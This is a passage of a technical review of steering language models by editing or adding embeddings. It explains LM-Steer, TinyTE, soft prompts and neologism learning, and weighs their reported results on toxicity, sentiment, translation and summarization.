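# Steering language models by changing word and input embeddings

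## How words enter and leave a language model as vectors

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. It computes with numbers, so it first turns each word of its input into a list of numbers, called a vector. It uses another set of vectors to score the words that might come next. Researchers call both kinds embeddings. The model learns them in training, along with its other parameters, and they normally stay fixed afterwards. In recent years researchers have begun to change them, hoping to shift the language, length or tone of what the model writes without retraining the rest of it. They disagree about how predictable the results are, partly because they mean different things by "a small change".

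### From text to the next token

The prompt "Alice bought some apples at the" is short enough to follow all the way through a language model. In *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025) fed variants of it to several open models.

A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word, from a fixed vocabulary. The Pythia models have a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and many newer models have more than twice as many. Models can split the same text differently. For example, Llama 2 splits the number 24 into two tokens, while Llama 3 keeps it as one. This example treats each word as one token, for a total of six.

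The model then looks up each token's input embedding in a table. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, write this step as h = Ex, where E is the table and x marks which token is at a given position, so the multiplication picks out one column of E. The embedding is a vector of 2,560 numbers in Google's Gemma-3-4B and 4,096 in many larger models. At this stage "apples" has the same vector in every sentence, because context comes in later.

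It comes in through a stack of layers. In each layer the model multiplies the vector at every position by learned matrices, which gives a query q, a key k and a value v. For the last "the", it compares the query with the key of each position so far and takes a weighted average of the values:

y(t) = Σ exp(q(t) · k(s) / √d) v(s) / Z(t), summed over positions s up to t

The dot multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, d is the number of entries in each vector, and Z(t) makes the weights sum to one. The layer adds y to the vector already at that position, transforms the sum further and passes the result on. So a change to the vector for "apples" can affect "at" and "the", which use its key and value, but it cannot affect "Alice", which comes earlier. The change passes through an exponential in every layer, and no short formula gives its effect on the model's output.

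What comes out at the last position is the final hidden state, h. The model takes the dot product of h with the output embedding u(v) of every token v in the vocabulary. Each product is that token's logit, its raw score. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, in the form that Han, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Word Embeddings Are Steers for Language Models*, take as their starting point:

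P(v | h) = exp(h · u(v)) / Σ exp(h · u(w)), summed over every token w in the vocabulary

Suppose a model's vectors have two dimensions, h is (2, 1), and there are three candidate tokens: "market" with output embedding (1, 1), "store" with (1, 0) and "red" with (−1, 0). Their logits are 3, 2 and −2, and their probabilities are about 73%, 27% and 0.5%. If the output embedding of "store" changes to (1, 1.5), its logit rises to 3.5 and its probability to 62%. In general, adding a vector δ to a token's output embedding changes its logit by exactly h · δ. There is no such simple formula for the effect of changing an input embedding.

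The model then picks either the most likely token or one from a weighted random draw, adds it to the text, looks up its input embedding and repeats the process.

### One table or two

An input embedding has to give the first layers useful information, while an output embedding has to separate one candidate token from another. Many models still use one table for both, mainly to reduce their size. This is called weight tying. Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, calculate that two separate tables make up 73% of the parameters of the smallest Pythia model but only 9% of one with 2.8 billion parameters. GPT-2 and Gemma share one table, while DeepSeek-V3 and OLMo 2 keep two. Models in the same family can differ. Qwen3 models share one table up to 4 billion parameters and keep two from 8 billion up. Llama 3 keeps two, but *Kronecker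 Embeddings* (2026) lists Llama-3.2 among the models that tie.

A table shared between input and output resembles an output table more than an input table. Lopardo and colleagues compared two versions of OLMo-1B, one with a shared (tied) table and one with separate (untied) tables. They fitted a linear map between the tables, then measured how well the vectors lined up using cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. The tied table scored 0.72 against the untied output table and 0.53 against the untied input table. When they trained a tied model from scratch, about 70% of the early training signal to the shared table came from the output side. The two OLMo versions were trained on somewhat different data, so the comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of tying, but a second pair of models gave the same ordering.

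Editing the row for "apples" in a shared table changes both how the model reads the word and how likely it is to write it. In *Are All Models Multimodal?*, Kielian, Dodhia and colleagues (2026) overwrote tens of thousands of Gemma-3-4B's input embeddings with vectors converted from other models. They split the shared table so that they could replace only the input copy. Using the new vectors for output as well lowered scores on PIQA, a two-choice test of everyday physical reasoning, by a further 2.7 to 5.1 percentage points.

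### Where a vector can change

The broadest intervention changes the embedding of every input token. *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations* (2026) repeatedly adds random noise to the embeddings of a whole question and its finished answer. The model had the least support for answer tokens whose probability varies widely under the noise.

A narrower method changes the embedding at a single position. *Soft Reasoning* (2025) replaces the embedding z of the first answer token with z + σε, where ε is a random vector and σ sets the size of the change, so each draw starts the model on a slightly different answer. Marro and colleagues chose a direction instead of drawing one at random. In the sentence about Alice, they inserted a point on the line between the embeddings of "apples" and "bananas", and Llama 3 continued the text as if the blend were an ordinary noun,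 though no token has that embedding.

Another approach is to add a new vector and leave the existing ones unchanged. Hewitt and colleagues add a made-up word (a neologism) to the vocabulary and train only its embedding, with the rest of the model frozen. The user then writes the word in a normal sentence, for instance to ask for the kind of answer it stands for. The model can take the word as input but cannot produce it. *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* (Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues, 2026) appends a trained vector to the prompt in place of a written instruction such as "Answer in Spanish". Both methods build on soft prompts, which are trained vectors placed in the input that need not match any word. The remaining place to intervene is the output table, which Han and colleagues transform as a whole.

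Changing embeddings differs from rewording the prompt, which can only swap some rows of the table for others and often disturbs more than the writer intended. The software described in *perturber* (2026) offers 68 edits that a human reader would see as leaving the text unchanged, but every one of them changes the tokens the model receives. The most disruptive family only adds quotation marks, spaces or line breaks around the text. An embedding perturbation can move one vector by any amount while keeping the token sequence the same. However, a vector that is not in the table cannot be accurately translated back into tokens. *Prompt Obfuscation for Large Language Models* (2024) uses this property to hide a company's instructions to its own model.

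Activation steering, a better-known method, adds a vector to hidden states inside the model, which already carry information from the context. Researchers usually get that vector by comparing hidden states with and without some behaviour, whereas steering tokens and neologisms must be trained by gradient descent through the model. *Steer LLM Latents for Hallucination Detection* (2025) puts the length of final-layer hidden states at about 140 in Llama-3.1-8B and 300 to 330 in Qwen-2.5-7B, while the input embeddings of a smaller Qwen2.5 model have an average length of about 1. A vector of length 1 is therefore as long as a typical word embedding at the input but tiny compared with the hidden state at the last layer. Adding a vector a to the final-layer hidden state h raises the logit of each token v by a · u(v), the same amount in every context, whereas transforming the output table shifts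 the logits by an amount that depends on h.

### What counts as a small change

A change can be small in length compared with a typical embedding, small compared with the distance to the nearest other token, or small in the number of values learned in training. A change that is small by one of these measures is often not small by another.

For example, a vocabulary might have three tokens with two-dimensional input embeddings: "apples" at (10, 0), "pears" at (10, 1) and "stones" at (0, −10). Adding (0, 0.6) to "apples" changes it by only 6% of its length, but the new point is closer to "pears" than to the original "apples". If "stones" moves to (0, −15), a change of half its length, the nearest token is still the original "stones" by a wide margin. Both edits change the same number of trained values, since each changes one vector of two numbers.

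A vector's length means little until one knows the model. Kielian and colleagues measured the average length of an input embedding in six models and found values from 1.03 in Qwen2.5-1.5B to 80.7 in Gemma-2-2B. A shift of length 1 is therefore about as long as a whole token's embedding in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but only about 1% as long as one in Gemma-2-2B. Much of the gap arises because Gemma multiplies its stored embeddings by the square root of their width, roughly 50, before using them. Vectors with the right directions can still fail if their lengths are wrong. When the same researchers shrank their converted vectors to length 1, which changes neither direction nor cosine similarity, Gemma-3-4B's accuracy on PIQA fell to about chance. Multiplying those vectors by one well-chosen number brought the best version back to 77.5%, compared with 78.7% for the unmodified model.

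Tokens in real vocabularies are much farther apart than those in the toy one. *LLaCO* (2026) reports that the cosine between a token and its closest neighbor averages only 0.23 in Qwen3-8B and 0.34 in Llama-3.1-8B. Most pairs of tokens are close to perpendicular, so it takes a lot of random noise to turn one token into another. In an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model, the noise had to be about 14 times as long as the token's own vector before some other token was nearest in direction half the time.

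Geometry explains this result. The model's vectors have 4,096 dimensions, and noise spreads over all of them, so only about 1/64 of the noise's length (one over the square root of 4,096) typically falls along any given token's direction. Among some 130,000 other tokens, the one best aligned with the noise gets about 4.4 times that share. For that token to match the original, the noise must be about 64/4.4, or 14.5, times the length of the original token's vector, which is close to the measured value.

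A push aimed straight at a vector's nearest neighbour can be some 25 times shorter than the noise and still reach the halfway point between them. In the same model, the average nearest neighbour has a cosine of 0.35, so if both vectors have length 1, the halfway point is about 0.57 away. Gradient descent also pushes vectors in chosen directions, so a model's tolerance of random noise is weak evidence of how much a trained vector of the same length might change its behaviour.

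Trained vectors also don't have to end up near any word. Kielian and colleagues also trained a converter that turns recorded speech into input vectors for a language model. In the Gemma models, its outputs were 1.02 to 1.12 times as long as an average token, but their median cosine with the nearest token was only 0.11 to 0.14, compared with 0.55 to 0.63 for real tokens. Steering tokens can end up close to a word or far from all of them. Radevski and colleagues found that their tokens for languages had a cosine of 0.44 to 0.52 with the language's name, closer than most ordinary tokens are to any neighbour. Their token for combining two instructions reached only about 0.1 with any other token. This was partly by design, because the token started at zero and a penalty in training pushed it away from the other steering tokens.

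Embedding methods look most modest when measured by the number of values they train. One new word in Gemma-3-4B is 2,560 numbers, less than a millionth of the model. But training can still change those numbers a lot. Hewitt and colleagues noticed that their new embeddings sometimes grew unusually long, and in some runs they penalized any length above 1. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026), a new token starts with the embedding of the word "thing". After training, its embedding was far from that of "thing" in Qwen and Gemma models, but still fairly close in OLMo, with a cosine similarity of 0.77.

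### What a control handle needs

To count as control, a change to the embeddings should push the output in a direction someone chose beforehand, and do so again on new prompts and phrasings. Showing that the output changed isn't enough, because random noise also changes it, and a result on one sentence doesn't establish that the effect will repeat on others.

The strength of a steering change should also be adjustable. Han and colleagues multiply their change to the output table by a number ε. A larger value steers more strongly, and a negative one steers towards the opposite style. The σ in *Soft Reasoning* can also be adjusted, but it only sets how widely the random draws spread.

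Adding a new word to a model has no side effects on prompts that leave the word out. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) points out that users who don't include the word get exactly the original model. An edit to an existing word's vector, by contrast, takes effect wherever that word appears. When a prompt does contain the new word, researchers have to check whether the word has made the rest of the answer worse. In one of their tests, Hewitt and colleagues had another model grade each answer from 0 to 2 on each of three criteria: whether it showed the intended concept, whether it was fluent and whether it still did what the user asked. They combined the grades so that a zero on any one made the total zero, which means an answer that showed the concept but was useless to the user would fail.

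Researchers who work on embeddings hold roughly three views of them. Some see embeddings as usable controls, because a few trained numbers can set the length, tone or language of a frozen model's answers. Others think embeddings work but nobody can read or trust them. In *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts* (2026), for example, the word closest to a trained vector did not indicate what the vector encoded. A third group sees embeddings chiefly as a weakness, because anyone who can write vectors directly into a model's input can steer it with something that a person checking the prompt cannot read.

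## The case for control by shifting the vectors of existing words

The simplest way to steer a model through its embeddings is to apply the same operation to every existing input or output embedding. LM-Steer does this by multiplying every output embedding by a trained matrix, and TinyTE does it by adding a trained vector to every input embedding. Both leave the rest of the model frozen. Their results are central to the case that existing embeddings can be used to control a model, though simpler explanations account for part of the results.

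### One matrix for every output embedding

Han and colleagues presented LM-Steer at a 2024 conference, with GPT-2 as their main test model. The method replaces each output embedding u with

u′ = u + εWu = (I + εW)u

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, and W is a square matrix with one row and one column for each entry of the embedding. The adjustable strength, ε, can be negative.

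With h as the final hidden state, this adds ε h · (Wu) to each token's logit. That term can be rewritten:

h · (Wu) = (Wᵀh) · u

where Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped. Transforming the whole output table therefore has exactly the same effect as leaving the table alone and replacing h with h + εWᵀh. Han and colleagues' own code changes the hidden state, because that is faster and avoids disturbing the input side of models that share one table. *EasySteer* (2025), a software library for steering, implements LM-Steer in the same way. So the method is also a form of activation steering at the last layer, with the difference that the vector it adds depends on h.

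For example, suppose h is (1, 1), word 1 has the output embedding (1, 0) and word 2 has (0, 1). Both logits are 1, so each word has a probability of 50%. Let W keep the first entry of a vector and flip the sign of the second. With ε = 0.1, the embeddings become (1.1, 0) and (0, 0.9), the logits become 1.1 and 0.9, and the probability of word 1 rises to about 55%. With ε = 0.5 it rises to about 73%, and with ε = −0.5 it falls to about 27%.

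The same W can have a different effect in another context. If h is (1, −1), setting ε to 0.5 raises both logits by 0.5, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. If h is (−1, −1), the same change makes word 1 less likely. A fixed list of bonuses and penalties for words couldn't vary with context in this way.

To train W, Han and colleagues use labeled text, such as toxic and non-toxic comments. Gradient descent adjusts W so that a positive ε makes text in the desired style more probable and a negative ε makes text in the opposite style more probable. They also train a second matrix that keeps the same sign for both kinds of text. This matrix captures the general differences between the comments and the model's original training data, so that W can specialize in the style. Training takes 1,000 updates on a single graphics card.

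In the largest GPT-2 model steered, W contains 1.6 million numbers, about 0.2% of the model. The default ε is 0.001, but a small ε doesn't imply a small change, because a W ten times as large with an ε a tenth as large gives the same model. Most of the tests used text generated at five times the default ε.

Han and colleagues also prove that a change of style is equivalent to a linear transformation of the output embeddings. The proof treats language as a hidden Markov model, a simple statistical model in which an unobserved state produces each word. It also leaves out the softmax and treats the dot product itself as a probability. Real language models meet neither condition, so the proof gives a reason to try the method but doesn't guarantee that it works.

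### Less toxic text, and what a word list can do

The main test was detoxification, making a model less likely to write insults, slurs and similar text. Han and colleagues had each model write 25 continuations, of up to 20 tokens, for each of 10,000 harmless prompts. An automatic classifier, Perspective API, scored every continuation for toxicity from 0 to 1. They reported the highest score among a prompt's continuations, averaged over prompts, and the probability of producing text that scores above 0.5. They measured fluency by perplexity, which is how badly a separate GPT-2 model predicts the text. Lower perplexity is better, although repetitive text can also score low.

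| Method | Model size | Average maximum toxicity | Probability of toxic text | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified GPT-2 | 117M | 0.527 | 0.520 | 25.5 |
| LoRA | 762M | 0.365 | 0.210 | 21.1 |
| DExperts | 762M | 0.314 | 0.128 | 32.4 |
| MuCoLa | 762M | 0.308 | 0.088 | 29.9 |
| Word blacklist | 762M | 0.270 | 0.154 | 18.3 |
| LM-Steer | 762M | 0.249 | 0.089 | 28.3 |
| LM-Steer | 345M | 0.215 | 0.059 | 43.6 |

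LoRA is a common fine-tuning method that trains small matrices alongside the model's own. DExperts adjusts the logits using two other models, one trained on toxic text and one on clean text. MuCoLa searches for continuations that satisfy a classifier.

The word blacklist is the most informative baseline. It learns one fixed bonus or penalty for each token and applies it in every context. This crude method comes close to LM-Steer on average maximum toxicity, with noticeably lower perplexity. Avoiding certain words is therefore enough to do well on a large part of the test. LM-Steer beats the blacklist more clearly on the probability of toxic text, but MuCoLa matches LM-Steer on that measure. LM-Steer's best toxicity scores come from the mid-sized model, with a real loss of fluency.

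The difference was smaller when people judged the text than when a classifier scored it. Four students compared 50 of LM-Steer's continuations with those of unmodified GPT-2. They judged LM-Steer's less toxic in 24.5% of comparisons and more toxic in 19%, and called the rest ties. One likely reason is that the automatic measure uses the most toxic of 25 continuations, while a single continuation of a harmless prompt is usually harmless even without steering.

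The method also worked on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, where average maximum toxicity fell from 0.364 to 0.265 with no loss of fluency. In the Pythia family, however, toxicity after steering rose with model size, from 0.208 in the smallest model to 0.328 in the largest. Han and colleagues take this as a sign that larger models are harder to control.

They also split W into ranked directions and listed the words that each direction affects most. The lists for the top directions contain mainly insults such as "stupid" and "idiot". A lower direction's list includes "disabled", "Republicans" and "gun", which suggests that steering away from toxic wording can also steer away from ordinary subjects. The lists are tidier than the raw result because the researchers dropped three of the first nine directions, which matched mostly symbols and non-English words, and used the toxicity classifier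 to choose which end of each direction to show.

### Sentiment, strength and transfer

In the sentiment test, the prompt often works against the steering. Han and colleagues trained W on sentences labelled as positive or negative and used a classifier to judge the continuations. With neutral prompts, the large LM-Steer model wrote positive text 91% of the time, compared with 50% for unmodified GPT-2 and 94% for DExperts. With prompts that GPT-2 always continued negatively, the figures were 41% for LM-Steer, 36% for DExperts and 26% for the word blacklist. The blacklist's perplexity was also more than twice as high. Context seems to matter more here than in detoxification, since a word that sounds positive after one phrase can sound sarcastic after another.

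LM-Steer was weaker at turning positive prompts negative, with 55% of its continuations staying positive, compared with 36% for DExperts.

Increasing the steering strength, ε, reduces toxicity gradually. Han and colleagues chose ε using a separate set of prompts. On those prompts, average maximum toxicity at the default setting was 0.542, slightly above that of the unmodified model. It fell to 0.473 at twice the default, 0.370 at five times and 0.306 at eight times, while perplexity rose from 24.2 to 31.3. In one of their examples, however, the subject changed along with the tone. The unsteered model wrote about improving a car engine, but the steered model wrote "What's on your mind?" twice in a row at three times the default and wrote about Netflix at five times.

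Two steering matrices can work at once, and their changes to each logit add up to ε₁ h · (W₁u) + ε₂ h · (W₂u). The styles still overlap, so steering towards negative sentiment also makes toxic text more likely. A steering matrix can also weaken an instruction's effect without overriding it. When Han and colleagues gave GPT-J ten prompts asking for broadly warm reviews, it wrote positive text 94% of the time. A matrix steering towards negative sentiment lowered that to 83%.

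A matrix trained for one model doesn't fit another directly, since their embeddings have different dimensions and meanings. To transfer it, Han and colleagues used 4,000 words in both models' vocabularies to fit a linear map H from the second model's embeddings to the first's. The second model then uses the matrix HᵀWH, with no further training on labelled text. This brought the two smaller GPT-2 models to an average maximum toxicity of about 0.31, close to that of DExperts. But the map is approximate, and generation became unstable at high strengths, so the researchers cut ε to a tenth of its usual value.

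Han and colleagues describe LM-Steer as a way to control wording. They don't expect it to control sentence structure or forms of persuasion that depend on reasoning. It also requires access to the model's embeddings, which many companies don't provide. They leave open whether input embeddings could steer a model in a similar way.

Later tests on newer models were less favourable. *EasyEdit2* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied LM-Steer to Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B. The share of continuations below the toxicity threshold rose from 58% to 64% in Gemma and from 58% to 73% in Qwen. The share of positive text barely rose, from 59% to 60% in Gemma and from 56% to 59% in Qwen, and Qwen's fluency score in the sentiment test fell from 5.0 to 3.3. Xu and colleagues note that LM-Steer is sensitive to its settings, so better tuning might improve these results somewhat. When Radevski and colleagues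 used LM-Steer as a baseline, it also did poorly on strict requirements such as exact word counts.

In GPT-2, a change in the middle of the model can steer the output more than a change at the end. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *From Black Box to Controller*, strengthened features linked to positive sentiment in the sixth of GPT-2 small's 12 layers. The model then continued 98% of negative prompts positively, with a perplexity of 34. LM-Steer's published result for the same model is 57%, with a perplexity of 54. By the last layer, the model has already done much of the computation that determines what it will write, and LM-Steer can only reweight the words that express it.

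### One vector for every input embedding

Tavares, Semedo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can be Efficiently Steered via Minimal Embedding Layer Transformations*, took up the question about input embeddings. Their method, TinyTE, is even simpler than LM-Steer. It adds the same trained vector b to the input embedding e of every ordinary token:

T(e) = e + b

Training changes only the entries of b, which number 2,304 in Gemma-2 2B, 3,584 in Qwen-2.5 7B and 4,096 in Llama-3.1 8B. It uses ordinary next-token prediction on examples of a task, such as articles with their summaries. The model still uses the original table for output, so b changes only the input embeddings. Setting b to zero restores the original model.

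It's not obvious how one constant could teach a model anything, since it carries no information about any particular word. The first attention layer gives part of the answer. For simplicity, take a single attention head, assume that b shifts every token, and ignore word order and the rescaling that models apply before attention. Let Q, K and V be the matrices that turn a vector into its query, key and value. Adding b gives

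q′ = q + Qb

k′ = k + Kb

v′ = v + Vb

All queries move by the same amount, as do all keys and all values. The score that sets how much position t attends to an earlier position s becomes

q′(t) · k′(s) = q(t) · k(s) + Qb · k(s) + q(t) · Kb + Qb · Kb

The last two terms are the same for every s, and adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the softmax, so only Qb · k(s) affects attention. It multiplies the attention weight on position s by exp(Qb · k(s)/√d), and the softmax then rescales the weights to sum to one. Since b adds Qb to the query at every position, every position gives more attention to tokens whose keys line up with Qb. If two earlier tokens had equal attention, and the exponent is 1 for one and 0 for the other, the split moves from 50/50 to about 73/27.

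The values change more simply. Because the weights sum to one, the weighted average of the new values is

y′(t) = Σ a′(s) v(s) + Vb

where a′(s) are the new weights. The layer adds this to the vector already at that position, which includes b. After the first attention step, then, every position carries the same extra signal, b + Vb, along with a different mix of its context. Training can choose a b that later layers treat much like an instruction to translate or summarize.

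In real models, b has a few more effects. Tavares and colleagues don't shift special tokens, such as the marker for the start of the text, so the terms with Kb apply to words but not to special tokens, and b can also move attention between the two. Llama, Qwen and Gemma rotate queries and keys according to their position, which makes those terms depend on distance, so b can shift attention towards nearer or more distant words. These models also rescale each vector before attention, so the same b makes a larger difference to a token whose embedding has a small norm.

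### Translation, summaries and instructions

Tavares and colleagues compared TinyTE with LoRA and with prompt tuning that used a single trained vector as the soft prompt. They tested summarization on news articles and translation on a standard Czech–English dataset. ROUGE-L and BLEU-4 measure how closely the output's wording matches a reference written by a person, and higher scores are better.

| Task and model | Unmodified | TinyTE | Soft prompt | LoRA |
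|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries (ROUGE-L), Gemma-2 2B | 21.6 | 32.2 | 30.1 | 37.1 |
| Summaries, Qwen-2.5 7B | 23.1 | 32.9 | 32.2 | 38.0 |
| Summaries, Llama-3.1 8B | 22.5 | 36.2 | 33.8 | 39.0 |
| Translation (BLEU-4), Gemma-2 2B | 6.0 | 24.0 | 25.1 | 25.9 |
| Translation, Qwen-2.5 7B | 13.0 | 23.9 | 24.2 | 27.4 |
| Translation, Llama-3.1 8B | 19.7 | 27.3 | 29.2 | 27.7 |

TinyTE achieved 66% to 83% of LoRA's improvement on summaries and 76% to 95% on translation, while training about 6,000 times fewer numbers. The soft prompt, which trains as many numbers as TinyTE, did worse than TinyTE on summaries but better on translation. Tavares and colleagues suggest that Czech is harder for TinyTE because the tokenizer breaks each word into about two pieces, compared with one in English, and these fragments may be more sensitive to a shift.

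Training more parameters didn't always improve results. Retraining the whole input table changes more than 500 million numbers, yet it scored lower than TinyTE on translation in two of the three models. Han and colleagues similarly found that retraining the embeddings worked less well for detoxification than LM-Steer's single matrix. One plausible explanation is that a shared operation also applies to words that are rare in the training data, while training each row separately does little for them.

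Tavares and colleagues also used TinyTE to teach a model to follow instructions. Llama-2-7b is a base model, trained only to continue text, and when they asked it for a poem about a sunset, it mostly repeated the request. After they trained b on Alpaca, a set of instructions with answers, the model wrote the poem. On 2,500 new instructions, as judged by GPT-4o, TinyTE did about as well as LoRA while training only 4,096 numbers instead of 20 million. Meta's chat version of the model was clearly better than both.

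### How much of the gain is format or length

These results show that b changes what the model does, but a higher score doesn't necessarily mean that the model translates or summarizes better. Tavares and colleagues scored the raw output, so stray text lowered the score. The model may just have learned to give the answer and stop.

Their translation results suggest this matters a lot. They also report the translation edit rate, which is the number of word edits needed to turn the output into the reference, as a percentage of the reference's length. An output of the right length can't score much above 100%, even if every word is wrong. Unmodified Gemma-2 scored 735%, so its outputs were on average at least seven times as long as the references. If a model gives a perfect 20-word translation and then adds 120 words of comments, at most a seventh of its words can match the reference, so its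 BLEU score will be low.

Of the three models, those that were wordier at the start gained more. Gemma-2 gained 18 BLEU points, Qwen-2.5 began with an edit rate of 243% and gained 11, and Llama-3.1 began at 150% and gained 8. However, the average edit rate is only a rough measure of wordiness, because a few very long outputs can dominate it. Qwen with TinyTE still had an edit rate of 147%, while a version that shifted only half the dimensions had one of 59%, even though their BLEU scores were within a point of each other.

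Results from a much smaller model, Qwen-2.5 with half a billion parameters, show how much such scores depend on a model ending its answers in time. After training on Alpaca with TinyTE, it scored 15.2 on ROUGE-L, below the 18.6 a model would get by repeating the question. The researchers found that it failed to end its answers, and its score rose to 26.4 when they removed the repetitions. The paper doesn't include a similar clean-up for the unmodified models in the translation test, which would have shown how much of TinyTE's gain remained.

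Work on reasoning models supports the same conclusion. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), researchers trained a single vector and added it to the hidden state at the last layer. The vector mainly made opening words such as "To" and "Step" more likely. Starting the answer with those words alone recovered about three-quarters of the gain in accuracy.

Better formatting can't explain all of TinyTE's gains. Tavares and colleagues also tested it on five tasks from SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests with short answers, such as whether one sentence follows from another. They scored the unmodified models by comparing the probabilities of the possible answers, so badly formatted text couldn't lower their scores, while the models with TinyTE had to write out the correct answer. TinyTE still raised the average score from 77.8% to 83.9% in Llama-3.1 and from 69.3% to 76.0% in Gemma-2.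 Some of this gain may come from correcting a habit, such as answering "yes" too often, but the models did choose the right answer more often.

So a large part of the improvement in translation and instruction following probably comes from changes in format and length, while the SuperGLUE gains come from more correct answers. Getting a model to answer in the right form is useful for control, but it is weaker evidence that a small shift in the embeddings can give a model new skills.

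### What blanking dimensions shows

Tavares and colleagues argue that TinyTE works because the input table has spare capacity. To test this, they chose a share of the table's dimensions at random and set each one to its vocabulary average for every token, so that it no longer helped to tell tokens apart. They then compared the altered model's outputs on 250 examples with those of the intact model, using BLEU, where 100 means identical text.

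With 20% of the dimensions blanked, translations scored 42 in Llama-3.1, 46 in Gemma-2 and 86 in Qwen-2.5. With half blanked, the scores fell to 17, 1 and 75. The outputs kept their meaning better than their wording. With 20% blanked in Llama, a separate model classified 76% of outputs as having the same meaning as the originals.

Some dimensions evidently matter much more than others. When the researchers blanked 1% of Llama's 4,096 dimensions (about 41), chosen by how much they vary across the vocabulary, the translation score fell to 33. Blanking a random 1% left it at 91.

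The link from this test to TinyTE is also indirect. Blanking erases differences between tokens, whereas adding b to two embeddings leaves the difference between them unchanged, so a model could tolerate one well and the other badly. Qwen-2.5 was by far the most tolerant of blanking, but TinyTE didn't help it more than the other models on summaries or translation. The best support for a connection comes from two weaker models, GPT-J and the smallest Qwen model, which tolerated blanking poorly and, with TinyTE, scored lower than repeating the question would.

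A more recent experiment moved the input embeddings themselves, in a much larger model. Roopa and Roopa (2026), in *Privacy-preserving inference on hosted models*, wanted to hide prompts from the company that runs a model. They trained a small network to shift each word's vector by an amount that depends on the rest of the prompt, while keeping the answers of a frozen Qwen3.8-27B as close as possible to the originals. After the shift, 30% of the words were closer to some other token's embedding than to their own. Accuracy on 1,490 multiple-choice questions fell only from 82.3% to 80.7%. (The disguise itself failed, because an attacker who could run the network was able to undo it.)

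The answers that changed were mostly those where the model's top two options had similar logits. Of the originally correct answers, 40% of those with a gap of less than half a logit became wrong, compared with 3 of the 597 with a gap of at least four. When Roopa and Roopa halved the shift, every word was still closest to its own embedding, but 33 correct answers became wrong. Word vectors do seem to have some room to move without changing the model's answers, at least in directions that training has selected as harmless. Even in those directions, a modest shift can change answers that the model was unsure about.

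### The size of the shift and unfamiliar inputs

Tavares and colleagues call their transformations minimal, which is true of the number of trained values. But they don't report the length of b, so readers can't tell whether it is short or long compared with a word's embedding. Nothing in the training they describe keeps it short. At each step, their optimizer, Adam, changes each entry by roughly the learning rate, which peaks at 0.0005. At that peak, a step across all 3,584 entries in Qwen has a length of about 0.03. A typical input embedding in a smaller Qwen-2.5 model has a length of about 1, so b could match it after a few dozen steps in a consistent direction. Training on the news summaries takes thousands of steps. Tavares and colleagues also don't test scaling b up or down, so they haven't shown that TinyTE's strength can be adjusted as LM-Steer's can.

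Tavares and colleagues report that performance drops significantly on inputs unlike the training data, but they don't test why. The derivation above suggests two reasons. First, the constant signal b + Vb pushes the model towards the trained task whatever the user has asked for. Second, b changes how much attention each token gets, and training only adjusts this for the kinds of tokens that appear in the training examples. With other text, b may draw attention to words that don't matter. Tavares and colleagues argue that perfectly trained TinyTE can never do worse than no TinyTE, because setting b to zero restores the original model. That holds for the data used to train b, but a vector that is ideal for summarizing news can still make the model worse on other inputs.

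Long inputs were less of a problem than the researchers expected. They had worried that errors would build up, because b shifts every token. With Gemma-2, TinyTE's summaries of the longest articles scored 77% as high as its summaries of the shortest. The figure was also 77% for LoRA, and 66% for the soft prompt. A version of TinyTE that learns to shift fewer dimensions as the input gets longer did slightly better, at 79%.

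## The case for control by learning vectors for new words

LM-Steer and TinyTE change every vector in a table at once. The alternative is to leave the table unchanged and train a few new vectors. Researchers first used these vectors as prefixes for particular tasks and, since 2025, have also used them as new words.

### From soft prompts to new words

Prompt tuning, which Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) described in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, puts extra vectors in front of the vectors of the user's text. Gradient descent adjusts the extra vectors to make the right answers more probable, while the rest of the model stays frozen. The researchers tested this on SuperGLUE with T5, a family of Google models, using 100 extra vectors per task. Prompt tuning did worse than retraining the whole model when the model was small, but did as well in the largest one,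 which has 11 billion parameters, with over 20,000 times fewer trained numbers per task.

The number of vectors also mattered less as models grew. Most of the T5 models needed more than one vector to do well, but the largest got strong results from a single one. *Soft Prompts for Evaluation* (2025) treats a behaviour as more accessible to a model the fewer trained vectors it takes to produce it, and calls the behaviour "natural" to the model if one vector is enough. On this view, a trained vector mostly brings out what a model can already do. A recent result from *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts* fits this view. A soft prompt trained to imitate a model improved by reinforcement learning closed 87% of the gap in next-token predictions between the frozen model and the improved one, mainly by making the frozen model more likely to check its intermediate results.

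A soft prompt usually serves one task and is separate from the user's sentences. In February 2025, *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* proposed using such vectors as words. It argues that people and models have different concepts, so each needs new words to refer to the other's. It demonstrated the idea with one word that controls the length of answers and another that makes repeated answers more varied. In October, Hewitt and colleagues published the first detailed tests of the method, which they call neologism learning.

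### How to train a new word

Most of their experiments used Gemma-3-4B-IT, the version of Gemma-3-4B trained to follow instructions. To make a word for short answers, they add a token to the vocabulary, which can be called ~short. The name is only for people, since the model receives just the vector. The vector starts as a copy of a neutral word's embedding. That word was "accurate" for the three concepts about length and "single" for four others.

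Hewitt and colleagues then put the new word in a sentence, adding "Give me a ~short answer" to each of 700 questions from LIMA, a collection of varied user requests. They paired each prompt with a preferred response, written by a stronger model under an instruction such as "Be as concise as possible", and a rejected response that reflected Gemma's default behaviour. Three samples per question gave 2,100 training examples per concept.

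The loss function for training the vector, called APO-up, can be written as

loss = −log σ(β(c − r)) − log σ(βc)

Here c is how much the log-probability of the preferred response has risen since training began, and r is the same quantity for the rejected response. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how quickly the loss responds. The first term falls as the preferred response becomes more probable relative to the rejected one, and the second falls as the preferred response becomes more probable than it was at the start of training.

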